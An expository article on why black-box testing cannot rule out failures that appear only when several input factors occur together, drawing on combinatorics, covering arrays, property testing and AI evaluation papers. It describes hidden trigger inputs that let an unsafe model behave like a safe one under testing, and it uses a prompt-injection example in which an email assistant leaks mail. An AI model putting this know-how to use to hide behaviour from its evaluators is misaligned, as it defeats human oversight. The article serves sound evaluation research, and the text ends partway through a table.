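# Limits of black-box testing for behaviour that depends on many inputs jointly

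## What a black-box test observes and what joint dependence means

Black-box testing examines a system only through its inputs and outputs. The tester sends an input and observes the output, but cannot see the source code or, in a neural network, the weights and internal activity. A query is one input together with the output it produces. Programmers have long tested software this way, and much of the safety evaluation of AI models does the same, with evaluators prompting a model many times before release and grading the answers. Even with careful grading, this method can miss behaviour that appears only when several parts of the input take particular values together, because the number of combinations grows so fast that a tester can try only a tiny share of them.

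In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, they would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users want every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which few they will need. Dijkstra concluded that black-box tests can reveal a bug but can never show that there is none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the internal structure. For a neural network, that would mean white-box access to the weights or the internal activity.

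### The system as a function

The multiplier's input is a string of 54 bits, and the simplest mathematical model represents the input to any system under test as a string of bits too. The tester lists n factors, which are parts or settings of the input that can vary, such as whether a document contains a certain word, whether the system may use a certain tool, or whether an image is blurred. Each factor is either off (0) or on (1), so an input x is a string of n zeros and ones. The system is a function f, with f(x) = 0 for a pass and f(x) = 1 for a failure, meaning that the system shows the behaviour the tester is looking for. Thirty factors give slightly more than a billion possible inputs.

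Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, use this function in part of their theory of what evaluations of AI models can establish. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses a closely related idea, a hidden yes-or-no variable inside the model that equals 1 on a set of trigger inputs. On all other inputs, the unsafe model's outputs match those of a safe one.

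Limiting each factor to two values is less restrictive than it seems. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a software fault that occurs when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", which is a pair of yes-or-no conditions. But the tester has to divide the scale in the right place. Someone who divides volume into "below 5" and "5 or more", and always uses 4 to represent the lower range, will never trigger this fault.

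Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next, and f(x) should be a probability. A prompt that fails on one run in twenty will still pass ten runs in a row about 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their general framework, where each task has a distribution of graded responses and the evaluator sees only the grades.

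Long conversations fit this description less well. From the second turn on, the input includes the model's own earlier replies, which the tester does not set, and every further turn adds factors. The tester can treat the entire history as a single long input, but n is then in the thousands.

The most serious omission is the choice of factors. Someone has to list the factors before f is defined, so any theorem about f covers only the listed factors. A factor left off the list still has a value in every test, whichever one the test set-up happens to give it. If language is left off and every test is in English, no combination of the listed factors will produce a failure that occurs only in another language. Wu and colleagues assume an evaluator who knows the full family of tasks in advance, and they note that in practice the family may be only partly specified.

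### Three factors that fail only together

Suppose an email assistant forwards a private message to a stranger only when three conditions all hold: it has permission to send without asking (A), a message in the inbox contains planted instructions (B), and the user has marked the request as urgent (C).

| A: may send without asking | B: planted instructions | C: marked urgent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
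| 0 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | pass |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | pass |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | pass |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | pass |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **fail** |

A tester who starts with all three factors off and switches on each factor alone, then each pair, sees all six tests pass. The failure occurs when A = B = C = 1. Because three factors must take particular values together to trigger it, the failure has interaction order three.

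A tester who wants to run fewer tests can cover all pairs with four rows. The inputs 000, 110, 101 and 011 contain, for any two of the factors, all four combinations of their values. This suite is a covering array for pairs, and all four of its tests pass. The remaining four rows (100, 010, 001 and 111) also cover every pair, and they include the failure. The aim of covering pairs gives no reason to prefer either suite, so a tester who picks the second finds the failure only by luck. NIST warns that testing all pairs is not enough, because many failures show up only when more than two conditions hold.

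### Conjunctions, parities and juntas

The email failure is a conjunction, a function that equals 1 exactly when every factor in a given set has its required value. The required value can be "off", so "A on and C off" is a conjunction of two factors. A conjunction of k factors equals 1 on a fraction 2^−k of all inputs, however many other factors there are. That is one input in eight for k = 3 and one in 1,048,576 for k = 20.

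The parity of a set of factors is 1 when an odd number of them are on. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end is a familiar example, because flipping either switch always changes the lamp. If the email assistant failed according to the parity of A, B and C, it would fail on four rows of the table, the three with a single factor on and the last row, where all three are on.

Conjunctions and parities of k factors both belong to a larger family, the k-juntas. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) defines a k-junta as a function of n variables that depends on at most k of them. For example, a system with 100 factors that fails whenever at least two of factors 3, 40 and 77 are on is a 3-junta, because the other 97 factors don't affect whether it fails. There are 2^(2^k) different functions on k given factors, which comes to 256 for k =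 3 and more than four billion for k = 5.

A k-junta that fails on any input fails on at least a share 2^−k of all inputs. If the k relevant factors of a failing input stay fixed, the other n − k can change freely and the result is still a failure, which gives at least 2^(n−k) failing inputs. A conjunction of k factors fails on exactly this share, the smallest possible for a k-junta that fails at all.

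Interaction order and junta size can differ. For example, a system might fail when factors 1 and 2 are both on, or 3 and 4, and so on up to 99 and 100. It depends on all 100 factors, but each trigger involves only two.

### Why a parity looks like a coin toss

Suppose failure depends only on the parity of k factors, meaning whether an odd or even number of them are on. A tester fixes fewer than k of these factors and averages the results over all settings of the rest. At least one factor is then free. Pair each input with the one that differs only in that factor. Changing the factor switches the count between odd and even, so exactly one input in each pair fails. The failure rate is therefore exactly one half, whichever factors the tester fixed and whatever their values. For example, it is 50% with factor A on and 50% with A off. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) state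 more generally that the parity functions are orthonormal when outputs are written as +1 and −1, so the product of two different parities averages to zero. A parity of k factors therefore has no correlation with any one of those factors or with the parity of any smaller set of them.

With a conjunction, by contrast, each correct guess doubles the failure rate. In the email example the rate is one in eight over all inputs, one in four among inputs with A on, and one in two among inputs with both A and B on. These increases can guide a tester who sees at least some failures. For a conjunction of 20 factors, the first correct guess raises the rate from one in 1,048,576 to one in 524,288, and a tester with a few thousand queries will almost certainly see no failures at either rate.

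So a failure that depends on a parity is easy to detect, even though its cause is hidden. It occurs on half of all inputs, so ten random queries would all miss it less than once in a thousand attempts. Wu and colleagues note in their closing discussion that if the tester knows the function is a parity, simple random sampling is enough to distinguish "never fails" from every alternative. The coin-toss result also applies only to averages. A tester who flips one factor of the parity and holds everything else fixed sees the outcome change every time.

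### Which claim the tests are meant to support

"The model passed" can mean different things. The strongest claim is that no input fails, meaning f(x) = 0 for all 2^n inputs, which a single failing input would refute.

A weaker claim is that failures are rarer than a stated rate under a stated distribution of inputs. This claim may not hold under a different distribution. Suppose that in the email assistant's test set each of the three factors is on in one case out of a hundred, independently of the others. The failure rate is then one in a million. A customer who lets the assistant send email without asking, and marks every request urgent, meets the failure whenever planted instructions arrive. If they arrive in one case out of a hundred, this customer's failure rate is 10,000 times the tested one. Srivastava bases his whole analysis on this gap between the test and deployment distributions,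 and gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. For language models, even writing down a distribution is hard. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, name this as a key difficulty in estimating how often severe behaviour occurs, and construct an artificial distribution of prompts so that the probability has a definite meaning.

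One can also claim that the function has a certain structure, for example that it depends on at most five factors. This alone is not reassuring, since a system that fails on every input depends on none of its factors (it is a 0-junta). But knowing the structure can make test results more informative. If the tester already knows that every failure is caused by a trigger of at most two factors, then testing all pairs of factor values without a failure establishes that no input fails. Without that knowledge, the same result is compatible with the table above. A thousand random prompts without a failure are evidence about the failure rate under the distribution that produced them, but they do not rule out that some input fails, and they provide little evidence about structure.

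### Adaptive testers and worst cases

Certifying a claim means establishing it with a stated probability of error. The number of queries this takes can depend on whether the tester is adaptive. An adaptive tester chooses each query based on earlier answers, while a non-adaptive tester fixes all queries in advance, possibly choosing them at random. Non-adaptive testing includes drawing random samples from a test set, which Srivastava calls passive evaluation, but it also includes carefully designed sets of queries such as covering arrays.

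The benefit of adapting is easiest to see after a failure. Suppose one input passes, another fails, and they differ in 64 factors. The tester takes the passing input, changes 32 of those factors to their values in the failing one, and runs the hybrid. If the hybrid fails, at least one of the changed factors matters; if it passes, at least one of the other 32 does. Repeating this halving for a total of six queries produces a passing input and a failing input that differ in a single factor. Algorithms that test for juntas rely on searches like this, but the search cannot begin until the tester has seen two different outcomes.

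A worst-case query bound is the number of queries a tester needs to succeed on every function in a stated class. An average-case guarantee concerns functions drawn from some distribution. For example, with ten on/off factors, the class might be all functions that fail on exactly one of the 1,024 inputs. A tester who works through the inputs in a fixed order needs 1,024 queries to reach the failure in the worst case, and about 512 on average if all the functions are equally likely. If in nine systems out of ten the failing input is the one with every factor on, starting with that input lowers the average to about 52, while the worst case stays at 1,024. The lower average depends on the assumption about which functions occur, and evidence for that assumption must come from outside the proof.

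"Worst case" has two meanings here. A worst-case query bound is taken over all the models the tester might be facing, whereas Wu and colleagues define worst-case risk for a single fixed model, as its highest expected loss on any task in a family.

### Property testing

Exact claims about f take many queries to check, so computer scientists have developed property testing, the study of fast randomised algorithms that decide only whether a function has some property or is far from having it. A function f is ε-far from a property if it differs from every function with that property on at least a share ε of all inputs. *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) uses a definition in which the tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 when f has the property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 when f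 is ε-far from it. These probabilities come from the tester's own random choices, so the guarantee holds for every f in these two cases, and repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as one likes. The guarantee does not cover functions that lack the property but are not ε-far from it.

The property "never fails" is a simple example. With ε = 0.01, the tester draws 110 random inputs and rejects the function if any of them fails. It always accepts a function that never fails, and it accepts one that fails on 1% of inputs or more less than a third of the time. It will also nearly always accept a function that fails on one input in a million, which the definition allows.

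Parts of this definition can be changed. Goldreich, in *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing*, notes that one can measure distance under a distribution other than the uniform one, which for an AI evaluation might be the deployment distribution. He also describes tolerant testing, where the tester must accept functions that are close to having the property. This is probably more realistic for a neural network, whose output may depend very slightly on almost every input. Bshouty and Haddad point out that a tester for one class need not work for a smaller class inside it. An algorithm that recognises 3-juntas, for example, may not recognise conjunctions of three factors.

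This scheme works poorly for rare failures. In *Relative-error monotonicity testing*, Chen, De and colleagues (2024) observe that every function with few 1s is close to the function that is 0 everywhere, which here means "never fails". A conjunction of 20 factors differs from "never fails" on fewer than one input in a million. Because "never fails" is a 3-junta, a tester for 3-juntas with ε = 0.01 may accept the conjunction, although it depends on 20 factors. Chen, De and colleagues propose dividing the number of inputs on which f and g disagree by the number on which f fails, instead of by 2^n. Any function f that ever fails is then at distance 1 from "never fails", however rare its failures are.

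Under the new measure, the tester also needs a supply of random failing inputs, which an evaluator who has so far seen only passes does not have. With that supply, the number of queries needed to test whether the failures form a conjunction grows only in proportion to 1/ε, according to *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists* (2025).

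## Proofs about ruling out every failure

Suppose a tester has queried a system with n on/off factors many times, and every query passed. To conclude that no input fails, the tester has to rule out every function that gives the same answers but fails on some other input. Without any assumption about the function, the tester must query all 2^n inputs. Knowing that only a few factors interact greatly reduces the number of queries needed, while knowing that the system is small barely reduces it.

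### One hidden failure

If some input z is untried, a system that never fails and a system that fails only on z would both have given the answers seen so far, so the tester cannot tell the two apart from those answers. This holds while any input remains untried, so the tester needs all 2^n queries for n two-valued factors to be certain that the system never fails. For 30 factors, that is 1,073,741,824 queries.

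A tester who accepts a good chance of finding the failure, rather than certainty, still needs nearly as many queries. If the failing input is equally likely to be any of the 2^n inputs, then q different queries include it with probability q/2^n, so finding it with probability p takes p·2^n queries. With 30 factors, a 1% chance takes about 10.7 million queries and a 95% chance takes about 1.02 billion, and each additional factor doubles these numbers.

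Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help here. As long as every answer is a pass, the tester's rule for choosing the next query produces a fixed list of inputs, which the tester could have written down before starting. Every answer is the same until a query reaches the failing input, and only then could the halving search described earlier begin.

This argument treats each answer only as a pass or fail. A language model's output contains more information than that, and a tester might notice that some passing outputs look odd and test similar inputs. The bound covers the worst case, in which every passing output is exactly what a safe system would have produced.

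### Random choices and Yao's principle

Testing inputs in a random order brings a small gain. No input is reliably last, so the expected number of queries is (2^n + 1)/2 wherever the failure is. For 30 factors, that is still about 537 million queries.

Computer scientists use a principle that Andrew Yao formulated in 1977 to show that no other way of using randomness does much better. A randomised tester is equivalent to a random choice among fixed procedures, because it could make all its random choices before testing begins. Suppose every fixed procedure does badly on average over some probability distribution of systems. Then any random choice among those procedures also does badly on average, so there must be at least one system on which the randomised tester does at least that badly. To prove a limit on all randomised testers, it is therefore enough to find one such distribution and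 show that every fixed procedure does badly on average over it.

If exactly one of the 2^n possible inputs triggers a failure, and each is equally likely to be that input, then any deterministic tester that makes q queries finds it with probability at most q/2^n. By Yao's principle, for every randomised tester that makes q queries, there is some choice of failing input that the tester finds with at most this probability.

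Allowing the tester to make mistakes does not help much either. Suppose it tries q of the 2^n inputs and must announce "never fails" or "fails somewhere", and each announcement has to be right with probability at least 2/3, as in property testing. When the system never fails, the tester wrongly announces a failure in at most one third of its random runs. Those same runs would give the right verdict on a system that fails on exactly one input. In the other two thirds, the tester announces a failure only if it tries the failing input, which happens in at most a share q/2^n of them, averaged over all possible failing inputs. The probability of a right verdict is then at most 1/3 + (2/3)(q/2^n), which reaches 2/3 only if the tester tries at least half of all inputs.

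### Unlimited inputs and systems with memory

Exhaustive testing is possible in principle when the number of factors is fixed, but impossible when inputs can be arbitrarily long or a program can run for any number of steps. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes the resulting asymmetry in terms of logic. One finite run can refute the claim that no input ever leads to a violation, however long the program runs, but establishing that claim takes a proof because no finite list of passed tests covers every case.

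Memory causes a related problem, because the answer to a query can depend on everything the tester sent before. Black-box checking uses only queries to build a model of the system with a finite number of states, then checks that model for violations. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) notes that nobody can be sure such a model is correct without a strong assumption, such as a limit on the system's number of states, and that such assumptions are typically unrealistic. The goal is therefore to find bugs quickly instead. The paper cites an earlier result for one elevator's software, where finding a bug took between 0.003% and 7% of the time needed to learn the complete model.

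For AI agents with a limited memory, the number of calls needed to rule out every failure is finite but grows exponentially with the size of the memory. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent whose context holds L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B. A tester who can only run the agent needs at least (B+1)^L + L − 1 calls in the worst case. With 30 entries that are each 0 or 1, this is about a billion calls, 29 more than the number of queries needed for 30 on/off factors.

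### Counting failures in a small circuit

Real systems are not arbitrary functions. Writing down an arbitrary function of 40 factors takes a table with more than a trillion entries, and most software is far smaller. A tester who knows the system is small might hope to need fewer queries.

Wu and colleagues prove that this knowledge is not enough. They consider Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and measure a circuit's size by its number of gates. The evaluator makes at most T queries, which it may choose adaptively and at random, and must then estimate the number of failing inputs, out of 2^n, to within M. If T(2M+1) ≤ 2^(n−2), no evaluator can do this with probability at least 2/3 for every circuit of at most s gates, even when s is only a constant multiple of n.

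The proof uses Yao's principle with two candidate models. Reading the n factors as binary digits turns each input into a number from 0 to 2^n − 1. The first model never fails, and the second fails on 2M+1 consecutive numbers, starting at a random point. A coin toss decides which model the evaluator gets. If the evaluator estimates M or fewer failing inputs, the estimate is off by more than M for the second model. Any higher estimate is off by more than M for the first. An evaluator who cannot tell the two models apart will therefore be wrong about one of them.

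As before, an evaluator who makes no random choices and sees only passes always queries the same T inputs. Each of these lies in at most 2M+1 of the possible intervals, so the chance that the random interval contains any of them is at most about T(2M+1)/2^n. The condition in the theorem keeps this to one quarter. In the other three quarters of cases the evaluator sees nothing but passes and gives the same estimate for both models, and the coin makes that estimate wrong half the time. The overall chance of error is at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than the permitted 1/3. (The word "about" is there because intervals do not wrap round from the last input to the first, which raises the chance of a hit slightly. The gap between 3/8 and 1/3 is wide enough to absorb this.)

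With n = 40 and M = 1,000, the condition allows T to be as large as 2^38/2,001, or about 137 million. An evaluator with that many queries cannot reliably distinguish a model with no failures from one with 2,001, and would be right at most 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The bound is close to the number of queries actually needed for these two models. An evaluator who knows that any failures form a block of 2,001 consecutive numbers is certain to hit the block by querying every 2,001st input, which takes about 549 million queries.

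The second model needs only a tiny circuit, which checks that the input is at least the interval's first number, a, and at most its last. For the first check, the circuit works through the binary digits from the least significant upwards, using an AND gate where the digit of a is 1 and an OR gate where it is 0. The second check is similar but needs some extra NOT gates. For 40 factors, the whole circuit has about 120 gates. Wu and colleagues use an interval because an arbitrary set of 2,001 inputs might require a much larger circuit. Anyone with white-box access could work out the two end points from the wiring, while a black-box evaluator could make about 120 million queries and still miss the failures.

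Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks and transformers but do not prove them. Extending the result to the simplest kind of network takes one short step. A single neuron can perform one of the two comparisons by adding up its inputs with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, and firing when the sum passes a threshold. Two such neurons and a third that combines them therefore make up the second model. The theorem does not address whether training ever produces anything like this.

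With 2,001 failures among 1.1 trillion inputs, about one random input in 549 million fails. Showing that fewer than one in a million fail takes far fewer queries than ruling out every failure.

### Scattered failures and adaptive testers

Srivastava also proves a bound for adaptive testers, but for the different task of estimating a model's average loss in deployment. The loss is between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the expected loss on trigger inputs and the expected loss on all others. In this proof, the unsafe models' triggers are scattered across the inputs. A random function h assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the triggers are the inputs whose number is below ε.

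To make adapting useless, Srivastava takes h to be a polynomial with m random coefficients, where m is the number of queries the tester may make. Knowing m − 1 values of this polynomial gives no information about its value at another input, just as knowing one point on a line gives no information about the line's height elsewhere. Each new query therefore hits a trigger with probability ε, however the tester chooses it, and the chance that any of the m queries hits one is at most mε. If none does, the answers are identical to those of a safe model. On average over h, the unsafe model's deployment loss exceeds the safe model's by εL, and the tester cannot tell whether to add this amount to its estimate. Srivastava concludes that for every adaptive tester there is a model on which the expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

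This bound is weak. Always answering "no failures" without testing gives no error on the safe model and an average error of εL on the unsafe ones. So the theorem shows that up to m queries cannot reduce the error much below a quarter of the error without testing. For example, if one input in 10,000 is a trigger, L is 1 and the tester makes 1,000 queries, the error is at least 0.0000225, compared with about 0.0001 without testing. At 10,000 queries the bound drops to zero.

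The argument also requires a deployment distribution spread over many more inputs than the tester can query. If customers only sent one input, a single query on that input would be enough. Srivastava assumes that the evaluator cannot access the deployment distribution. Srivastava also acknowledges that the results concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary training produces them.

Srivastava shows that, on average over h, the triggers make up a share ε of any distribution, including the deployment distribution. This construction therefore does not yield a model that looks safe in testing and is dangerous in use. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have hidden behaviours that no efficient black-box tester can find.

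### Limiting how many factors interact

In the first two proofs, the failures depend jointly on nearly all the factors. When only one input fails, the failure depends on all n factors. In the interval example, a trigger of k factors (a combination of their values that causes failure whatever the other factors are) would make at least 2^(40−k) inputs fail. Only 2,001 inputs fail, so every trigger involves at least 30 of the 40 factors. Suppose instead that the tester knows every failure comes from a trigger of at most t factors.

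If every test in a covering array passes, then no input fails. Any failing input would contain a trigger of at most t factors, some test in the array would contain the same values, and that test would have failed. Certainty therefore requires as many tests as there are in the smallest covering array, and a short calculation with random tests gives an upper limit on that number.

There are C(n,t) ways to choose t of the n factors and 2^t ways to set them, so the suite has C(n,t)·2^t combinations to cover. A random test, in which a coin toss sets each factor, contains any given combination with probability 2^−t. N random tests all miss it with probability (1 − 2^−t)^N, which is at most e^(−N/2^t). Adding this up over all combinations, the expected number that the suite misses is at most

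C(n,t) · 2^t · e^(−N/2^t).

The average number of combinations that a random suite of N tests misses falls below 1 once N is larger than 2^t · ln(C(n,t)·2^t). Since the number missed is always a whole number, at least one suite of this size must then miss none. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016) present this argument in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, and it goes back to work by Stein, Lovász and Johnson. For a random suite to cover every combination with 99% probability, it needs about 4.6·2^t more tests.

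For 1,000 factors and t = 6, the formula gives about 2,500 tests. The tests must cover 88 quadrillion combinations, but each test covers 1.4 quadrillion of them, one for every set of six factors. If the assumption about triggers is right and all 2,500 tests pass, none of the 2^1000 inputs fails. For t = 20, the formula gives about 115 million tests.

No method can do much better than this, because the factor of 2^t is unavoidable. Any t factors have 2^t combinations of values, and each test contains only one of them, so a suite needs at least 64 tests for t = 6 and 1,048,576 for t = 20. *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) uses a stronger bound. If a suite covers all combinations of any t factors, the tests with factor 1 on must cover all combinations of any t − 1 of the remaining factors, and so must the tests with factor 1 off. Each increase of t by one therefore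 at least doubles the number of tests, starting from the minimum for pairs.

Mathematicians know the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover all pairs of on/off factors. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which six tests cover every combination of settings for any two of ten factors, which have 1,024 settings in total. Each factor is on in three of the six tests, and no two factors are on in the same three tests or in exactly opposite ones. This covers every pair because, for instance, two factors that were each on in half the tests but never on together would have to be exact opposites. There are 20 ways to choose three tests out of six, and keeping only one from each pair of opposites leaves ten, one for each factor. With 14 tests, the same method handles up to 1,716 factors. The table shows the results for 1,000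 factors.

| Factors that may interact (t) | Simple lower bound, 2^t | Stronger lower bound | Random tests that suffice, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | 56 | 436 |
| 6 | 64 | 224 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,584 | 62,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.67 million | 115 million |

The number of tests depends much less on the number of factors than on how many of them interact (t). At t = 6, going from 1,000 factors to 2,000 adds about 270 tests, and a million factors would need only about 5,200. A tester who is unsure whether a factor matters can include it without adding many tests. But the suite more than doubles when t increases by one.

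Factors with more than two values require more tests, because t factors with v values each have v^t combinations instead of 2^t. For 54 factors with three values and t = 6, Sarkar and Colbourn calculate that 17,236 random tests are enough. They reduce this to 13,162 by stopping after 12,402 random tests, when only a few hundred combinations remain uncovered, and adding one test for each. Some values also exclude each other, since a prompt cannot be both empty and in French, for example. Serra and colleagues point out that once some pairs of values are impossible, finding the smallest suite that covers the remaining pairs becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This difficulty may not matter to a tester who can accept a suite somewhat larger than the minimum.

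A tester who can accept a small chance of error needs far fewer tests. A system with a trigger of at most t factors fails on at least 2^−t of all inputs, so about 3·2^t random tests reveal a failure with probability 95%. That is about 190 tests for t = 6 and 3.1 million for t = 20, regardless of the number of factors. The 95% applies only if the tester draws the tests at random after the system is fixed. Removing the chance of error requires the larger number of tests in the table, but the tester can then reuse the suite on other systems with the same factors, including systems whose designers have seen the tests.

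Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues examine a compromise in which the suite fully covers most, but not all, sets of t factors. They show that about 2^t · ln(2^(t−1)/ε) tests can cover all but a share ε of these sets. The tester builds such a suite by generating random tests and adding the mirror image of each, with every factor switched. For t = 6 and ε = 1%, about 520 tests are enough, again for any number of factors. But with 1,000 factors, the remaining 1% could be nearly 14 trillion sets of six, and the suite may miss a failure that depends on one of them.

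All these savings depend on the limit t, which the tests themselves cannot confirm. A random suite of 2,500 tests, sized for six factors, misses about 76 billion combinations of seven, but these are only about one in 330 million, so the suite would still catch almost any seven-factor trigger. Its chance of catching a given 20-factor trigger is about 0.24%. Setting the limit slightly too low therefore does little harm in practice, but the tester has almost no protection if it is far too low. The limit of six comes from records of software failures, in which researchers have observed at most six interacting factors.

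## Proofs about estimating failure rates

A tester who only wants to show that failures are rare needs no assumption about how many factors interact. The failure rate p is the probability that the system fails on a random input from a stated distribution. Random sampling puts an upper limit on p for any system, but showing that failures are rarer takes more queries.

### The 3/m rule

Suppose the tester draws m inputs independently from the distribution and all of them pass. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, where p is the failure rate, so all m pass with probability (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, so a system with a higher failure rate would pass all m inputs less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m). For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about ln(20)/m, or 2.996/m, which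 statisticians round to 3/m.

| Claim about the failure rate | Passes needed, 95% confidence | Passes needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below one in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below one in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below one in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| Below one in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the risk, and the true risk may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can overstate how common a side effect is when no trial patient had it.

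The derivation doesn't use the number of factors or the interaction order. Wu and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee relies only on independent sampling, not on the structure of the model. Setting p = 2^−t in the rule gives the earlier figure of 3·2^t random tests for a trigger of t factors. The rule also works for models that sample their replies at random, as long as each query is a fresh input with a single reply. If one of the m queries fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/m.

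### Benchmarks without a failure

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. A model that gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or one in 174. Passing all the prompts in a benchmark of 2,100 would lower the bound to 0.14%. The 520 passes are good evidence against a failure rate of one prompt in 100, because a model with that rate would pass them all only 0.5% of the time, but a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass them all 59% of the time.

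Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more prompts than bounding one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. That is about twelve times the 299 prompts needed to bound one model's rate at 1%.

These figures are calculated as if the prompts were independent draws, but benchmark authors often write families of prompts from one template. A model that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others well, so the extra prompts add less information. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and ρ = 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the bound would rise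 to about 1.1%. This is only a rough approximation, as Kaur notes.

Several replies to the same prompt also form a family. For its model Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. This interval does not give the share of replies that are harmful, which is what matters to users, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Similarly, an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

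Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the grader recognises only half of all failures, the tester sees them at half their true rate, and the bound doubles to 6/m.

### Failure rates too low to test

If a query costs one cent, supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 queries costs about $30. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in a million costs about $30,000, and fewer than one in a billion about $30 million. Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when software began to control aircraft. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a common requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They do not consider it excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

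Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to black-box test a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Such a system must have a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A single copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. If the system processes ten inputs a second, the requirement allows fewer than three failures per 10^15 inputs.

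Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. A tester with no prior view who has seen t hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. Reaching a median of a billion hours to the next failure therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing, or 114,000 years. A prior belief helps only if it is already strong. In a simple case of their formula, the median after testing is the prior median plus the number of failure-free hours, so a thousand hours of testing can support a median of a million hours only if the prior median was already 999,000 hours.

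Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that, for one military command system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times once 130 had. They also cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester needs a new run of passes after each repair.

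Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version.

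Testing may not reveal that versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

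Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their basic message still held, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They argue that with so many tests, the remaining doubt is increasingly about whether the test equipment and the grading can be trusted. They also reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Language models are relatively well suited to large amounts of testing, since an evaluator can run many copies at once.

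### Two factors that start to occur together

The factors of an input can also occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose a customer-service model reveals account details only when the user writes in Portuguese (A) and attaches a scanned form (B). Each factor occurs in 1% of inputs in both testing and deployment. The test designer chose languages and attachments independently. In deployment, however, all the Portuguese messages come from one branch, whose customers always attach a scanned form, and nobody else attaches one.

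| A: Portuguese | B: scanned form | Share of test inputs | Share of deployment inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 98.01% | 99% |
| on | off | 0.99% | 0% |
| off | on | 0.99% | 0% |
| on | on | 0.01% | 1% |

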